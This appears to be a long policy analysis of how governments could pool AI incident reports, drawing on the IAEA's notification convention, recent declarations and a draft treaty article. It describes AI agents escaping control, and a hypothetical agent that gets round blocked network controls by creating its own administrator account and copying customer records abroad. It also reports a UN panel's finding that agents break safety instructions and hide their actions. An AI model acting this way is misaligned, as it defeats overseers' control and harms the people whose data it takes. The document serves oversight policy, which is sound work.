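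A state that takes part may still report falsely. The Soviet Union filed yearly declarations while it was running a huge secret biological weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. No official body checks the declarations, so a false one is as easy to file as an accurate one. An AI pool that relied on yearly declarations would probably get the same mixture of gaps and unverifiable claims. Simple forms and help with filing would close some of the gaps, but exposing false claims would require outside evidence, such as reports from victims.

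### Models of cyber-information sharing

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, found that sharing information about cyberattacks lets firms reach a given level of security for less money. But each firm also has a reason to spend less and rely on the others, so without incentives firms share and invest too little. Governments in a pool might cut their own monitoring in the same way. If every member expected the American or British institute to find the runaway agents, fewer officials would be looking for them. A pool could require governments to meet a minimum standard of monitoring before they join.

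Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, modelled two competing firms and reached a more encouraging result. When one firm invests or shares more, the other has reason to do the same. Sharing is also more valuable in more competitive markets and for larger firms. This gives some reason to think that rival AI developers could benefit from sharing, even though they have secrets to protect. Both papers are theoretical, and governments have more at stake in national security than firms have in sales, so the papers are most useful as a guide to which incentives to look for.

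### Combining the remedies

Several small remedies together might persuade a country with frontier developers to report, though no single one is likely to. In the example with 20 members, such a country loses 4 a year by reporting. Suppose limits on how members use reports, together with redaction, cut the cost of a report from 5 to 3, and the 18 user countries each send the developer's country a report worth 0.1 to it, or 1.8 in total. Its loss would fall to 0.2. Technical help worth 0.02 from each user country would cover that, and each user country would receive two reports together worth 2 in return.

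Redaction would also make the reports less useful. If it halved the value of the reports from the two developers' countries, each user country would have to provide about 0.04 in help, which is still little for reports worth 1. Collecting this help would be harder, because each user country would prefer that the other 17 provide it.

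## A small group of countries or all of them

In the example of a 20-member pool, the 18 countries that only use AI models could make it worthwhile for the two with frontier developers to report. Governments have not agreed on who would belong to such a pool. The two designs under discussion in late 2026 were a broad appeal that any country's leader can sign and a small voluntary pilot that could grow later.

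### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and UN members to explore creating an international institution for AI. They also ask governments and regional organisations to strengthen transparency, including through "shared reporting of serious safety incidents".

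"Shared reporting" could mean that governments would report to one another, which is how *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, interprets it. It could also mean that governments would ask companies to file one report with all of them. Either way, the signatories have not said what makes an incident serious, how soon a report is due or who should receive it. The Call is not binding and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes.

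News reports differ on the number of signatories. The official copy, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists 22 names from the day of the launch. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, so the names represent 20 countries:

- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Türkiye;
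- **Asia and the Gulf:** Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates;
- **elsewhere:** Australia, Canada, Kenya and South Africa.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, perhaps because another had signed by then. The Straits Times reported that 11 more had endorsed the Call by 28 October, including France, Switzerland, Cyprus and Sierra Leone, while The Independent Singapore counted nine later signatories, so the total by then was about 30.

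The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), and neither did South Korea. None of the original 20 countries is home to a developer on the scale of OpenAI or Google, but several, including Australia, Canada and Germany, have been hit by runaway agents. The Call is therefore mostly an appeal from countries with victims to companies and governments elsewhere.

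### Singapore's pilot

Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, took a narrower approach at the online meeting that Norway and Finland hosted on 28 October. He advised leaders against starting with an "elaborate new international architecture" and suggested that smaller groups of interested countries from different regions develop practical tools first, CNA reported. For incident reporting, he proposed these steps:

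1. Participants agree on a common set of incident categories and on what information to share.
2. They explore how to collect and exchange the information securely.
3. They run the exchange, see what works and identify the practical difficulties.
4. They then consider a wider framework.

The pilot would include the failures and near misses that users of frontier models encounter. This suits the countries that signed the Call, because their own hospitals, banks and ministries hold this information. They could share most of it without an American company's consent, although some contracts with developers may restrict what a customer can disclose. Wong also said that any exchange should respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities, according to EconoTimes.

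Participation would be voluntary. He invited interested "parties" as well as countries, which leaves room for companies, but he named no members.

Wong does not seem to regard the pilot as a substitute for a stronger institution. *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies* (Zaidi, 2026) reports that on 12 October he called for an independent watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten its requirements. The founders of such a body would at least learn from a pilot what reports look like and how many arrive.

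Finland and Norway did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot when they announced the expert-level talks, and by early December there was no public list of members, start date or draft set of categories. Singapore and China announced joint AI governance initiatives on 21 November, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils green shipping, AI governance initiatives with China*, but nothing public connects these with the pilot.

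### The Paris declaration

A third text appeared on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and AI companies together in Paris. The official list of signatories in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine governments and nine companies. Early press coverage reported six governments and ten companies. The governments on the official list are Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Britain and Japan had not signed the Call in September. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral.

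The Paris text is more specific about incidents than the Call. Its signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents, including early warning signs of serious harm, which would cover many near misses. They foresee exchanges between governments and between companies and governments. Recognizing the value of these steps is weaker than promising to take them, and the signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

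Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre on law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the Paris declaration but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). His criticism also applies to the Call and to a voluntary pilot. The declaration has one advantage over both because OpenAI and Anthropic signed it themselves. The US treasury secretary attended the meeting (ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad*, 2026), but his government did not sign.

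### The case for a small allied pool

A government decides what to put in a report based on the recipient it trusts least. If each government that receives a secret report has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, through a spy, a careless official or a court order, the chance of a leak is about 4% with four recipients, 20% with 22, and 85% with 192, which is every other member of the UN. A government that would accept a 10% risk could send the report to at most ten others. The 1% is invented, and real governments' risks differ a good deal, but the total risk grows with membership whatever the figure.

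The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have shared intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance since the early Cold War, and they already have secure networks, rules for classified documents and officials who know one another. Their cyber agencies also publish joint advice, including an April 2024 guide to deploying AI systems securely. If they pooled AI incident reports, they would not need a new agreement on classified information, and only a few governments would have to consent before a report was passed on.

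Recent events are less encouraging. Membership of the Five Eyes did not get Australia an earlier warning of the Medicare breach. There is no public sign that any American agency knew of the breach before OpenAI wrote to Australia, so the alliance may have had no warning to give. Membership also did not protect Britain's early access to American models in September.

A small pool would also exclude many countries that have something to contribute. The Five Eyes, for example, does not include Singapore, Germany, Kenya or Japan. A wider allied pool could use the membership of the network of AI safety institutes, which would bring in all four, though Germany would take part through the EU.

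### The case for universal membership

An AI agent looking for a way to finish its task may find one in any country, whether or not that country belongs to an alliance. In the hypothetical case of the Californian agent, the victims were in France, Australia and Singapore, and a Five Eyes pool would have warned only Australia.

Many countries that use AI models but don't develop them have few specialists and no developer to question, so a foreign report may be their only way to learn that a model they rely on behaves dangerously. The Call's signatories accepted this in principle, since they want countries in all regions to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Members also have to supply reports, and a government has little reason to share its near misses with a group it cannot join.

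Membership also affects whether other countries believe a pool's reports. If a dozen rich countries restricted an Indian or Chinese model because of secret reports, the developer's government would suspect them of protecting their own companies. According to the Tribune, India has consistently argued that governance must not become a way to freeze the gap in AI capability. India would probably find a warning more credible if Indian officials could read the evidence.

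Universal membership has practical limits, however. A UN body could not include Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Many members could not store a secret log safely. If all 193 governments had to agree on the definition of an incident, the negotiations might last longer than the models in question stayed in use. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, argues that countries can agree on a few practical matters, including incident reporting, without regulating AI in the same way (Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). That makes agreement easier, but countries would still have to settle the wording.

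### Deep and broad agreements

Political scientists have studied the choice between small and large agreements in trade, the environment and arms control. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states keep most of their treaty promises partly because many treaties demand little. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deep agreements give states more reason to cheat and therefore need enforcement.

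This suggests that if members of a universal voluntary pool promised to share only incidents they already publish, nearly all of them would probably comply and nobody would learn much. High participation would therefore be poor evidence that the pool was working. A better test would be the number of reports that had not appeared anywhere else.

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by the same three authors, models how an agreement grows. It finds that cooperation goes deeper if a few keen states set up the agreement and admit others as they become willing than if all of them negotiate it together from the start. The European Union grew roughly this way, from six founders to 27 members, and each newcomer had to accept the existing rules. The finding favours Wong's plan to begin with a small group, provided that the group sets demanding rules before it expands. A pilot that starts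 with vague categories to attract members would lose this benefit.

In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), Michael Gilligan showed that the trade-off between how many countries join an agreement and how much it requires of them comes largely from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. If members can take on different obligations, a reluctant country can join without weakening the others' commitments. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave developing countries ten more years to phase them out, and every UN member has since joined.

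An AI pool could vary the duty to report in the same way, with frontier developers' home countries reporting escapes and near misses in testing, and user countries reporting failures in everyday use. But Gilligan's argument applies less well to secrets. Ending production of a chemical costs a country the same whether ten or 190 others have joined the treaty, whereas sharing a secret report becomes riskier with each new reader. Together, the research and the calculation on leaks suggest a pool with many members and varied duties, in which only a few governments see the most sensitive material.

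These models are abstract and were not developed for incident reports. They also assume that governments know what they want from an agreement, which is doubtful for a technology that changes every few months.

### One incident, four mixed designs

Suppose a Kenyan mobile-phone company uses an AI agent built on an American frontier model to maintain its network. On 3 May 2027 the network's controls block the agent from changing a setting. The agent creates an administrator account for itself, makes the change and copies some customers' call records to a server abroad. Engineers notice that evening and shut the agent down.

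There are three things to share. The first is a short alert that names the model version and advises users to stop agents from creating accounts. The second is the Kenyan company's log, with customers' details removed, and the third is the American developer's test results, which show that an update in April made the model more likely to get round a refusal. Companies in 40 countries use the same version, including a German electricity supplier and a Ugandan bank. This example assumes that the developer has given its results to the US government and that Washington is willing to join each pool.

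**Inner and outer tiers.** An inner group of perhaps ten governments with strong security, including the American and German ones, sees everything. All other members receive only alerts. Kenya sends its log to the inner group, whose analysts connect it with the test results and alert all members within a day or so. Germany can then test its own agents for the same behaviour. Kenya never learns why the agent misbehaved, and might reasonably decide not to share its next log. The tiers would be fairer if the country where an incident happened could see the whole file on it, although the United States might then put less in the file.

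**Regional hubs.** Each region has an office that collects its members' reports and exchanges summaries with other regions. Europe may be closest to having one. Caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that Finland and Estonia asked for EU-level measures to respond to serious AI incidents, in a letter seen by Politico, and that Hungary has proposed a network of national contact points for cases where a developer loses control of a model. In the Kenyan case, an African hub would pass the log to Uganda the same day, which is useful because neighbours often share suppliers. Germany would get a summary after two handovers. The test results would stay in a North American hub, so this design handles users' reports much better than developers' records.

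**A shared summary with details held back.** Every member sees a one-page summary of each incident, and the contributor keeps the rest and decides who may see it. Kenya describes the refusal, the new account and the model version. A German official recognises the version, calls Nairobi and gets the log that night. Washington files its own summary, naming the April update as the likely cause, and considers each request for the test results. It would probably share them with Germany but might well refuse Uganda. The design requires little trust at the start, but it works only if the summaries are specific enough for officials to see when they should ask for more, which "an agent exceeded its permissions" would not be on its own.

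**Open membership with conditions.** Any country can join if it names a receiving authority, staffs a contact point day and night, stores reports securely and can keep them confidential under its own law. All members see everything. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention is a partial precedent, since countries outside Europe can join it by invitation. FIRST, the association of cyber response teams, requires existing members to sponsor a new one. If Kenya met the conditions before May, it would get the test results as well as the alert, while Uganda, with its application still pending, would get nothing. Unless richer members paid for the equipment and training that poorer applicants need, the conditions would mostly keep out the countries that the Call's signatories promised to include.

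| Design | What Kenya sees | What Germany sees | What Uganda sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner and outer tiers | Alert and its own log | Alert, log and test results | Alert |
| Regional hubs | Alert and its own log | Alert and a summary of the log | Alert and log |
| Shared summary | Summaries and its own log; test results if Washington agrees | Summaries; log and probably test results on request | Summaries; log if Kenya agrees |
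| Open accession | Alert, log and test results | Alert, log and test results | Nothing until it joins |

The Ugandan bank needs only the alert to protect itself. An alert like this reveals almost nothing sensitive, because it names a version that customers already use and a permission they should remove. Any of the designs could therefore send such alerts to every country, including non-members. The argument over membership would then be only about who receives logs and test results.

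The shared summary looks like the best starting point for a pilot. It closely fits Wong's first step, since agreeing on categories and information amounts to writing the summary form. It also lets trust develop between pairs of governments. After a year of requests, members would know which governments others were willing to send logs to, and they could later make that group an inner tier. They would have better evidence for that choice than if they had formed an alliance in advance. The drawback is that a member that few others trusted would see little beyond the summaries.

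### If Washington and Beijing keep their own line

The United States and China chose a bilateral channel. The Tribune complains that the powers have "built a private room for themselves" while middle powers were asking for something wider, and that the other 191 UN members can only wait for news. It also warns that a dialogue about stability between two rivals could become an effort to write everyone's rules. For example, if the two governments agreed that only physical damage counts as an incident, companies elsewhere might adopt the same test, and a breach like the one at Medicare would go unreported.

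An official in Washington could answer that a group without the two main producers has little to share, because the best records of an escape from testing are in the developers' logs. Most of the Call's signatories have no legal right to those logs.

That answer is right about escapes, but it overstates what the two governments could contribute, since, as Delo notes, neither yet gets the necessary information from its own companies. The European Commission, which signed the Call, can already demand reports from American developers that sell in Europe, and could share them if it found a lawful way to do so. Victims hold evidence too, as the Australian government did. When a Chinese developer releases a model that anyone can download, its users see failures that the developer may never hear about, and together they could plausibly know more about the model than Beijing does.

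The pool would still depend on American goodwill for any information from inside OpenAI or Anthropic that European law does not cover. Britain learned in September that this goodwill can lapse quickly.

The Tribune advises India to use its leverage now, while the definition of an incident is still open. The same advice would suit Singapore, whose officials talk regularly to both Washington and Beijing. Tan made his case for incident reporting at a forum on ties with China, where he said countries need channels "that remain open, even when competition is intense". If the pilot's members published their categories before Washington and Beijing settled a threshold, the two governments could borrow them. Duty officers in China and Kenya would then at least mean the same thing by "serious", even if they never exchanged a report.

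## An incident role for the UN or an IAEA-style agency

If many countries pooled their incident reports, some office would have to receive the reports and pass them on. People who want a global AI office often take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model, usually because of its inspectors. The agency also has separate rules for accidents, which are closer to what such a pool would need.

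### What the IAEA does after an accident

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Two days later radiation alarms went off at a Swedish power station more than 1,000 kilometres away, and the Soviet government acknowledged the accident that evening. That September governments adopted the IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986), which now has more than 120 parties.

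The duty to report falls on the state that has jurisdiction or control over the facility, even if a private company runs it. It begins when radioactive material escapes, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and affect safety in another country. The state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and where. It must then promptly send them any information it has on the cause, the size and content of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and protective measures. The cause may be "assumed or established", so a state cannot wait for its investigation to finish.

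The IAEA immediately passes the notice to all its members and gives the details to any member that asks. Members may use the details freely unless the sender supplied them in confidence. Every party must name a contact point available at all times, and the agency keeps the list up to date. A state that reports late faces no penalty. If two parties disagree about what the convention requires, either can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice after a year, but a state may opt out of both when it joins.

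The convention does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons. It covers six kinds of facility and activity, from "any nuclear reactor wherever located" to the use of isotopes to power spacecraft, and weapons are not among them. States may still report such accidents voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would. In August 2019 an explosion during a test of a secret Russian missile killed at least five nuclear specialists and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Despite its declaration, Russia released information slowly, and several of its monitoring stations stopped sending data to an international network.

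The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency also run a system that helps countries learn from unusual events at nuclear power plants, including events that harmed nobody. National regulators submit reports on these events, which stay within the participating countries so that regulators can be candid.

The IAEA's inspections are separate from its accident notification system and have a different legal basis. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agree to let the IAEA check that they are not diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons. The inspectors count and measure this material but do not investigate accidents. The agency's safety experts visit a plant only when its government invites them. Governments could therefore copy the notification system for AI without accepting inspections.

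### The event scale

The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale in 1990 to help officials explain events to the public. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Level 0 is for events with no safety significance. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was rated level 5, and Chernobyl was rated level 7.

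Officials rate an event on its effects on people and the environment, its effects inside the plant, and the failure of safety measures. Under the third criterion, an event that harmed nobody but left few safeguards working can be rated as high as 3. This criterion would work well for AI agents. If Services Australia had rated its incident by how many barriers the agent got past, it would have had a reason to call the AI Safety Institute on the first day.

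The country where an event happens rates it, which is the scale's main weakness. After the earthquake of 11 March 2011, Japan first rated the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi power station a 4. France's nuclear safety authority considered it a 6 within days. Japan raised its rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April. Much of the delay was probably due to missing measurements in a disaster zone, but governments also have reasons to prefer a lower rating.

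### Slow notice at Fukushima, and none in 2017

Japan did report the Fukushima accident, but it shared information poorly. The IAEA mainly passed on what Japanese officials had confirmed, and its director-general, Yukiya Amano, publicly asked for faster and fuller reports before flying to Tokyo. Without waiting for these, the United States advised its citizens on 16 March to stay 80 kilometres from the plant, while Japan had evacuated people within 20 kilometres. In April South Korea complained that Japan had released contaminated water into the sea without warning it. Members later asked the IAEA to publish its own analysis of what might happen in an emergency.

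In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally, but no country reported a release. French experts traced it to somewhere between the Volga and the Urals, and a large group of scientists later concluded that it had most likely come from a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals. Russia denied that any of its plants had had an accident. The levels elsewhere in Europe were too low to be dangerous, so even if the scientists were right, Russia could argue that the IAEA's convention on early notification of nuclear accidents did not require it to report the release.

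Cases like these two would be harder to resolve if they involved AI. Ruthenium drifts with the wind, so scientists could use weather data to estimate where it came from. An AI agent can attack from a rented server anywhere, and the researchers who found the attempts on Canada's national library could not confidently say whose agents had made them.

### What the UN already has

The UN has two AI bodies, and neither collects incident reports. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly created both in one resolution in August 2025, as governments had promised in the Global Digital Compact the year before.

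The **Independent International Scientific Panel on AI** has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They write a yearly report and shorter briefs on non-military AI. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. The UN neither reviews nor approves its findings.

The **Global Dialogue on AI Governance** is a meeting where governments, companies and others discuss cooperation. It was first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, as a United Nations press briefing had announced. Four days later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Dialogue has no duty officer and no standing line to governments.

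On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the breach the subject of its first brief. According to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel called neglect of basic cyber-security the immediate lesson, but it was more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

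The UN panel's brief distinguishes random mistakes from consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. According to the passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, better planning skills can reduce mistakes, but they make an agent with a wrong goal more effective at reaching it. The panel also found simultaneous failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that these systems will remain controllable.

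The UN panel's account was useful to governments without AI specialists, which could read the analysis of experts from every region instead of relying on the developer's. But the panel has no power to demand logs, and its count of the agents, as summarised in dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, is the same as METR's. If OpenAI had published nothing and kept METR out, the panel would have had very little to analyse. Secretary-General António Guterres seemed aware of this when he encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel.

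### What the proposals would add

The UN's own advisers scaled back their initial idea. The High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that Guterres appointed in 2023, listed "Monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response" among the functions of a future system in its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The final report, also titled *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), instead proposes a twice-yearly policy dialogue where governments could voluntarily share significant incidents that had stretched or exceeded the capacity of their agencies. The advisers considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one at that stage.

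Their threshold is so high that the Medicare breach would not have met it, since Services Australia closed the security hole on the day its staff confirmed it. Meetings every six months would also be too infrequent for alerts. The General Assembly then created the dialogue but did not include incidents among its themes.

The advisers' best argument for using the UN is that many countries don't belong to other AI initiatives. They looked at seven initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries, all in the G7, had joined every one, while 118 countries had joined none.

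Academic designs have focused on standards. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho and colleagues, 2023) compares four possible institutions: a scientific commission, a governance organisation, a body to spread access to AI, and a joint safety project. The governance organisation, which is closest to the IAEA, would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and possibly monitor compliance through methods ranging from self-reporting to visits. Incident reports could inform this work but are not its purpose.

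*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify countries rather than companies, based on whether their regulation met agreed standards. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries AI chips. The organisation would not handle individual incidents, but it could require countries to have a working authority for receiving incident reports before certifying them. That would give governments a much stronger reason to collect reports than a voluntary code would.

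In 2024, a group of scientists that included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and several prominent Chinese researchers met in Venice and called for international bodies to prepare for AI emergencies, according to Al-Sibai's *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment*.

On 13 October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and around 400 others from 34 countries published an open letter on AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. They want an international body to set standards for containment (the technical barriers around a system) and to keep a registry of significant security incidents, which would eventually become public (CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*). Reporting containment failures to the body would be mandatory, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48. They also asked developers to keep these systems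 off external networks at first.

The letter does not give the proposed body any legal authority, and its signatories want governments and experts to develop the body together. A registry of containment failures would cover the breaches of 2026 well, but it would miss failures in systems that stay where they were installed, such as a hospital system that gives wrong doses. It would therefore be poorly suited to the everyday failures that Singapore's pilot is meant to collect.

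In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. He presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and share the benefits of AI, particularly with poorer countries, and did not give it a role in incidents. A Chinese action plan published at the same time called for sharing information about threats and building emergency mechanisms, but did not assign either job to the new organisation. Members could add an incident role later, though many Western governments would hesitate to send sensitive reports to an office in Shanghai.

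| Body or proposal | Legal basis | What triggers a report | Access to records | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA notification system (exists) | Treaty | A release that may cross a border and affect safety | Affected states may ask questions | Notice goes to all members; details on request |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue (exist) | General Assembly resolution | Nothing | None | Panel's reports and briefs are public |
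| UN advisers' dialogue, 2024 | Voluntary sharing at a UN meeting | An incident that strains or exceeds state capacity | None | Not specified |
| Governance organisation, Ho and colleagues | New organisation of states | Not specified | Possibly self-reports, monitoring and visits | Not specified |
| Certification body, Trager and colleagues | New organisation, backed by trade restrictions | Not specified | Reviews of national regulation | Certification would have to be known to importers |
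| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | Left to governments | A containment failure or significant security incident | "Independent oversight", with powers undecided | Eventually public |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | New organisation of states | None announced | None announced | None announced |

### Objections and replies

The United States is the biggest obstacle. On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his country opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). His administration had already complained in its 2025 AI Action Plan that too many international efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" (Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*).

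Supporters could answer that a duty to warn does not limit what anyone may build. The United States joined the nuclear convention in 1988 under Ronald Reagan, who generally opposed regulation, and Trump has agreed to exchange warnings with China. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed the October letter, said cooperation on reporting doesn't require every country to regulate in the same way, Arab48 reported. This reply is only partly convincing, because governments know about nuclear reactors through licensing them, but Washington cannot warn others about an AI agent unless the developer tells it. A duty on the American government to warn would therefore require a duty on American companies to report, which they would reasonably call regulation.

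Some governments may see no need for a new body. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to CNA. She may be right about Europe, but the act's secrecy rules make it hard to share what the EU learns with Kenya or Australia. Yann LeCun, the most prominent AI pioneer who did not sign the letter, thinks the recent breaches mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. His view is a reason for less alarm, but it is hardly a reason to oppose reporting, since aviation's reports have helped to fix engineering failures. The signatories themselves called some of the breaches "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*.

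Negotiating a treaty could take years. The nuclear convention took only months, but the shock of Chernobyl helped its drafters, and so did the voluntary reporting guidelines that the IAEA had published the year before, which they could turn into law. An AI registry could give treaty drafters a similar starting point. The registry itself would need no treaty, and states could debate its categories while using them.

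Critics also say that AI is nothing like uranium, because fissile material is scarce and inspectors can weigh it, whereas anyone with a model's weights can copy them in minutes. This is a serious objection to inspections modelled on the IAEA's, because counting declared models would prove little about undeclared ones. It is a much weaker objection to a notification system, which needs an incident that crosses a border and a contact to notify. For notification, the important difference is that an AI incident may leave no physical evidence. Sweden could measure radiation from Chernobyl, but a country may never notice an AI agent in its networks.

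Leaks are a stronger reason for caution, because an AI agent's log is far more sensitive than radiation measurements. The body could limit the damage from a leak by never receiving the log, since its registry needs only a short account of which barrier failed and what fixed it.

The Royal Society, Britain's science academy, pointed out that AI can amplify harms that have other causes, so it isn't clear what counts as an "AI-specific" incident for reporting (Royal Society). If a bank's fraud filter fails during a cyberattack, for example, officials might or might not file it as an AI incident. A registry that began with containment failures would avoid most of these disputes, but its record would be narrow.

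A registry without inspections therefore looks like the most realistic start. Canada, Australia and Britain could each enter cases they already know about without asking an American company. The registry's weakness would be gaps in the entries from the countries with the most developers, and it would have no way to prove those gaps existed.

### An early-notification article for AI

A treaty article could follow once the registry had shown which categories work. The draft below adapts the 1986 convention clause by clause and notes where states would probably disagree.

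1. **Scope (from Article 1).** "This article applies when an AI system gains unauthorised access to computer systems in another state, or is likely to, through the activities of a party or of persons or companies under its jurisdiction or control." *Contested:* the developer, the user and the data centre may be in three countries, and each government will point to the others. The draft could make every party that knows of the incident responsible until one of them sends the notice.
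2. **Activities covered (Article 1).** "Training, testing, internal use and commercial operation of frontier models, and of agents built on them." *Contested:* the list omits military and intelligence use, as the nuclear list omits weapons. Without that gap the major powers would not sign, but a government could then describe an embarrassing test as military.
3. **Reports from companies (no equivalent in 1986).** "Each party shall require developers and operators to inform its contact point within 24 hours of having reason to believe that such an event has occurred." *Contested:* by Washington above all, for the reasons already given, and by companies that want to finish their checks first.
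4. **Notice (Article 2).** "The party shall forthwith notify the states that are or may be affected, and the body, of the event, its nature, when it began and whether the system is still running." *Contested:* by intelligence agencies, whose own access to a foreign network a warning might expose.
5. **Details (Article 5).** "The party shall promptly provide, as available, the addresses and accounts used, the model version, the assumed or established cause and the measures taken, with regular updates." *Contested:* the model version and the cause, if the model is unreleased.
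6. **Confidentiality and use (Article 5).** "Recipients shall respect any condition of confidence, and shall not use the information for penalties or trade decisions without the sender's consent." *Contested:* by prosecutors and victims, who would want an exception for deaths and serious injuries.
7. **Role of the body (Article 4).** "The body shall at once pass the notice to all members, without naming victims, and the details to affected states." *Contested:* by countries that are not affected, because the nuclear text lets any member ask for the details.
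8. **Questions (Article 6).** "The party shall, as far as reasonably practicable, respond promptly to questions from affected states." *Contested:* as soon as anyone asks for more than answers.
9. **Contact points (Article 7).** "Each party shall name a contact point that is available at all times." This should be the easiest clause to agree on, and the body could test it with regular calls.
10. **Other events (Article 3).** "Parties may report near misses, and events in activities this article does not cover." Nobody would object, and few would probably use it.
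11. **Help (Article 8).** "On request, the body shall help a party without frontier developers to search its networks for traces of an event." *Contested:* over who pays, and over who may look inside a government's computers.

An AI convention could copy the nuclear convention's final clauses almost unchanged. The nuclear convention entered into force 30 days after three states, Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway, had agreed to be bound. Three willing governments could start an AI version just as quickly, although it would carry few warnings until a country with frontier developers joined. Amendments to the nuclear convention need a two-thirds majority and then separate consent from each state. That is too slow for AI, so the list of activities and the definition of a frontier model should go into an annex that members can revise every year.

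Washington might accept the first clause more easily if it used the American term "control incident" rather than the EU's wording. The guidance that defines the term is aimed mainly at training and evaluation (Eurasia Review), but negotiators could still start from its definition.

An AI body would differ most from a national regulator on the eighth clause. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), a design for one country, would let a government agency coordinate emergency containment and then investigate the cause, for instance with extensive rights to query the model. States with frontier developers are unlikely to give an international body such rights soon. The body would have to ask for information, as the IAEA did in March 2011, and could at least publish which questions had gone unanswered.

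If the draft had applied to the Medicare breach, it would have saved about four weeks. OpenAI would have told the American contact point by 13 August, and Canberra should have heard within hours.

The draft would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which inspired most of the proposals, because the developer and the victim were both American and the breach crossed no border. The US government might have had to issue a warning while the agents still had a way onto the open internet, since they could have reached a foreign system next. But according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI first detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, and by then there may have been nothing left to warn about.

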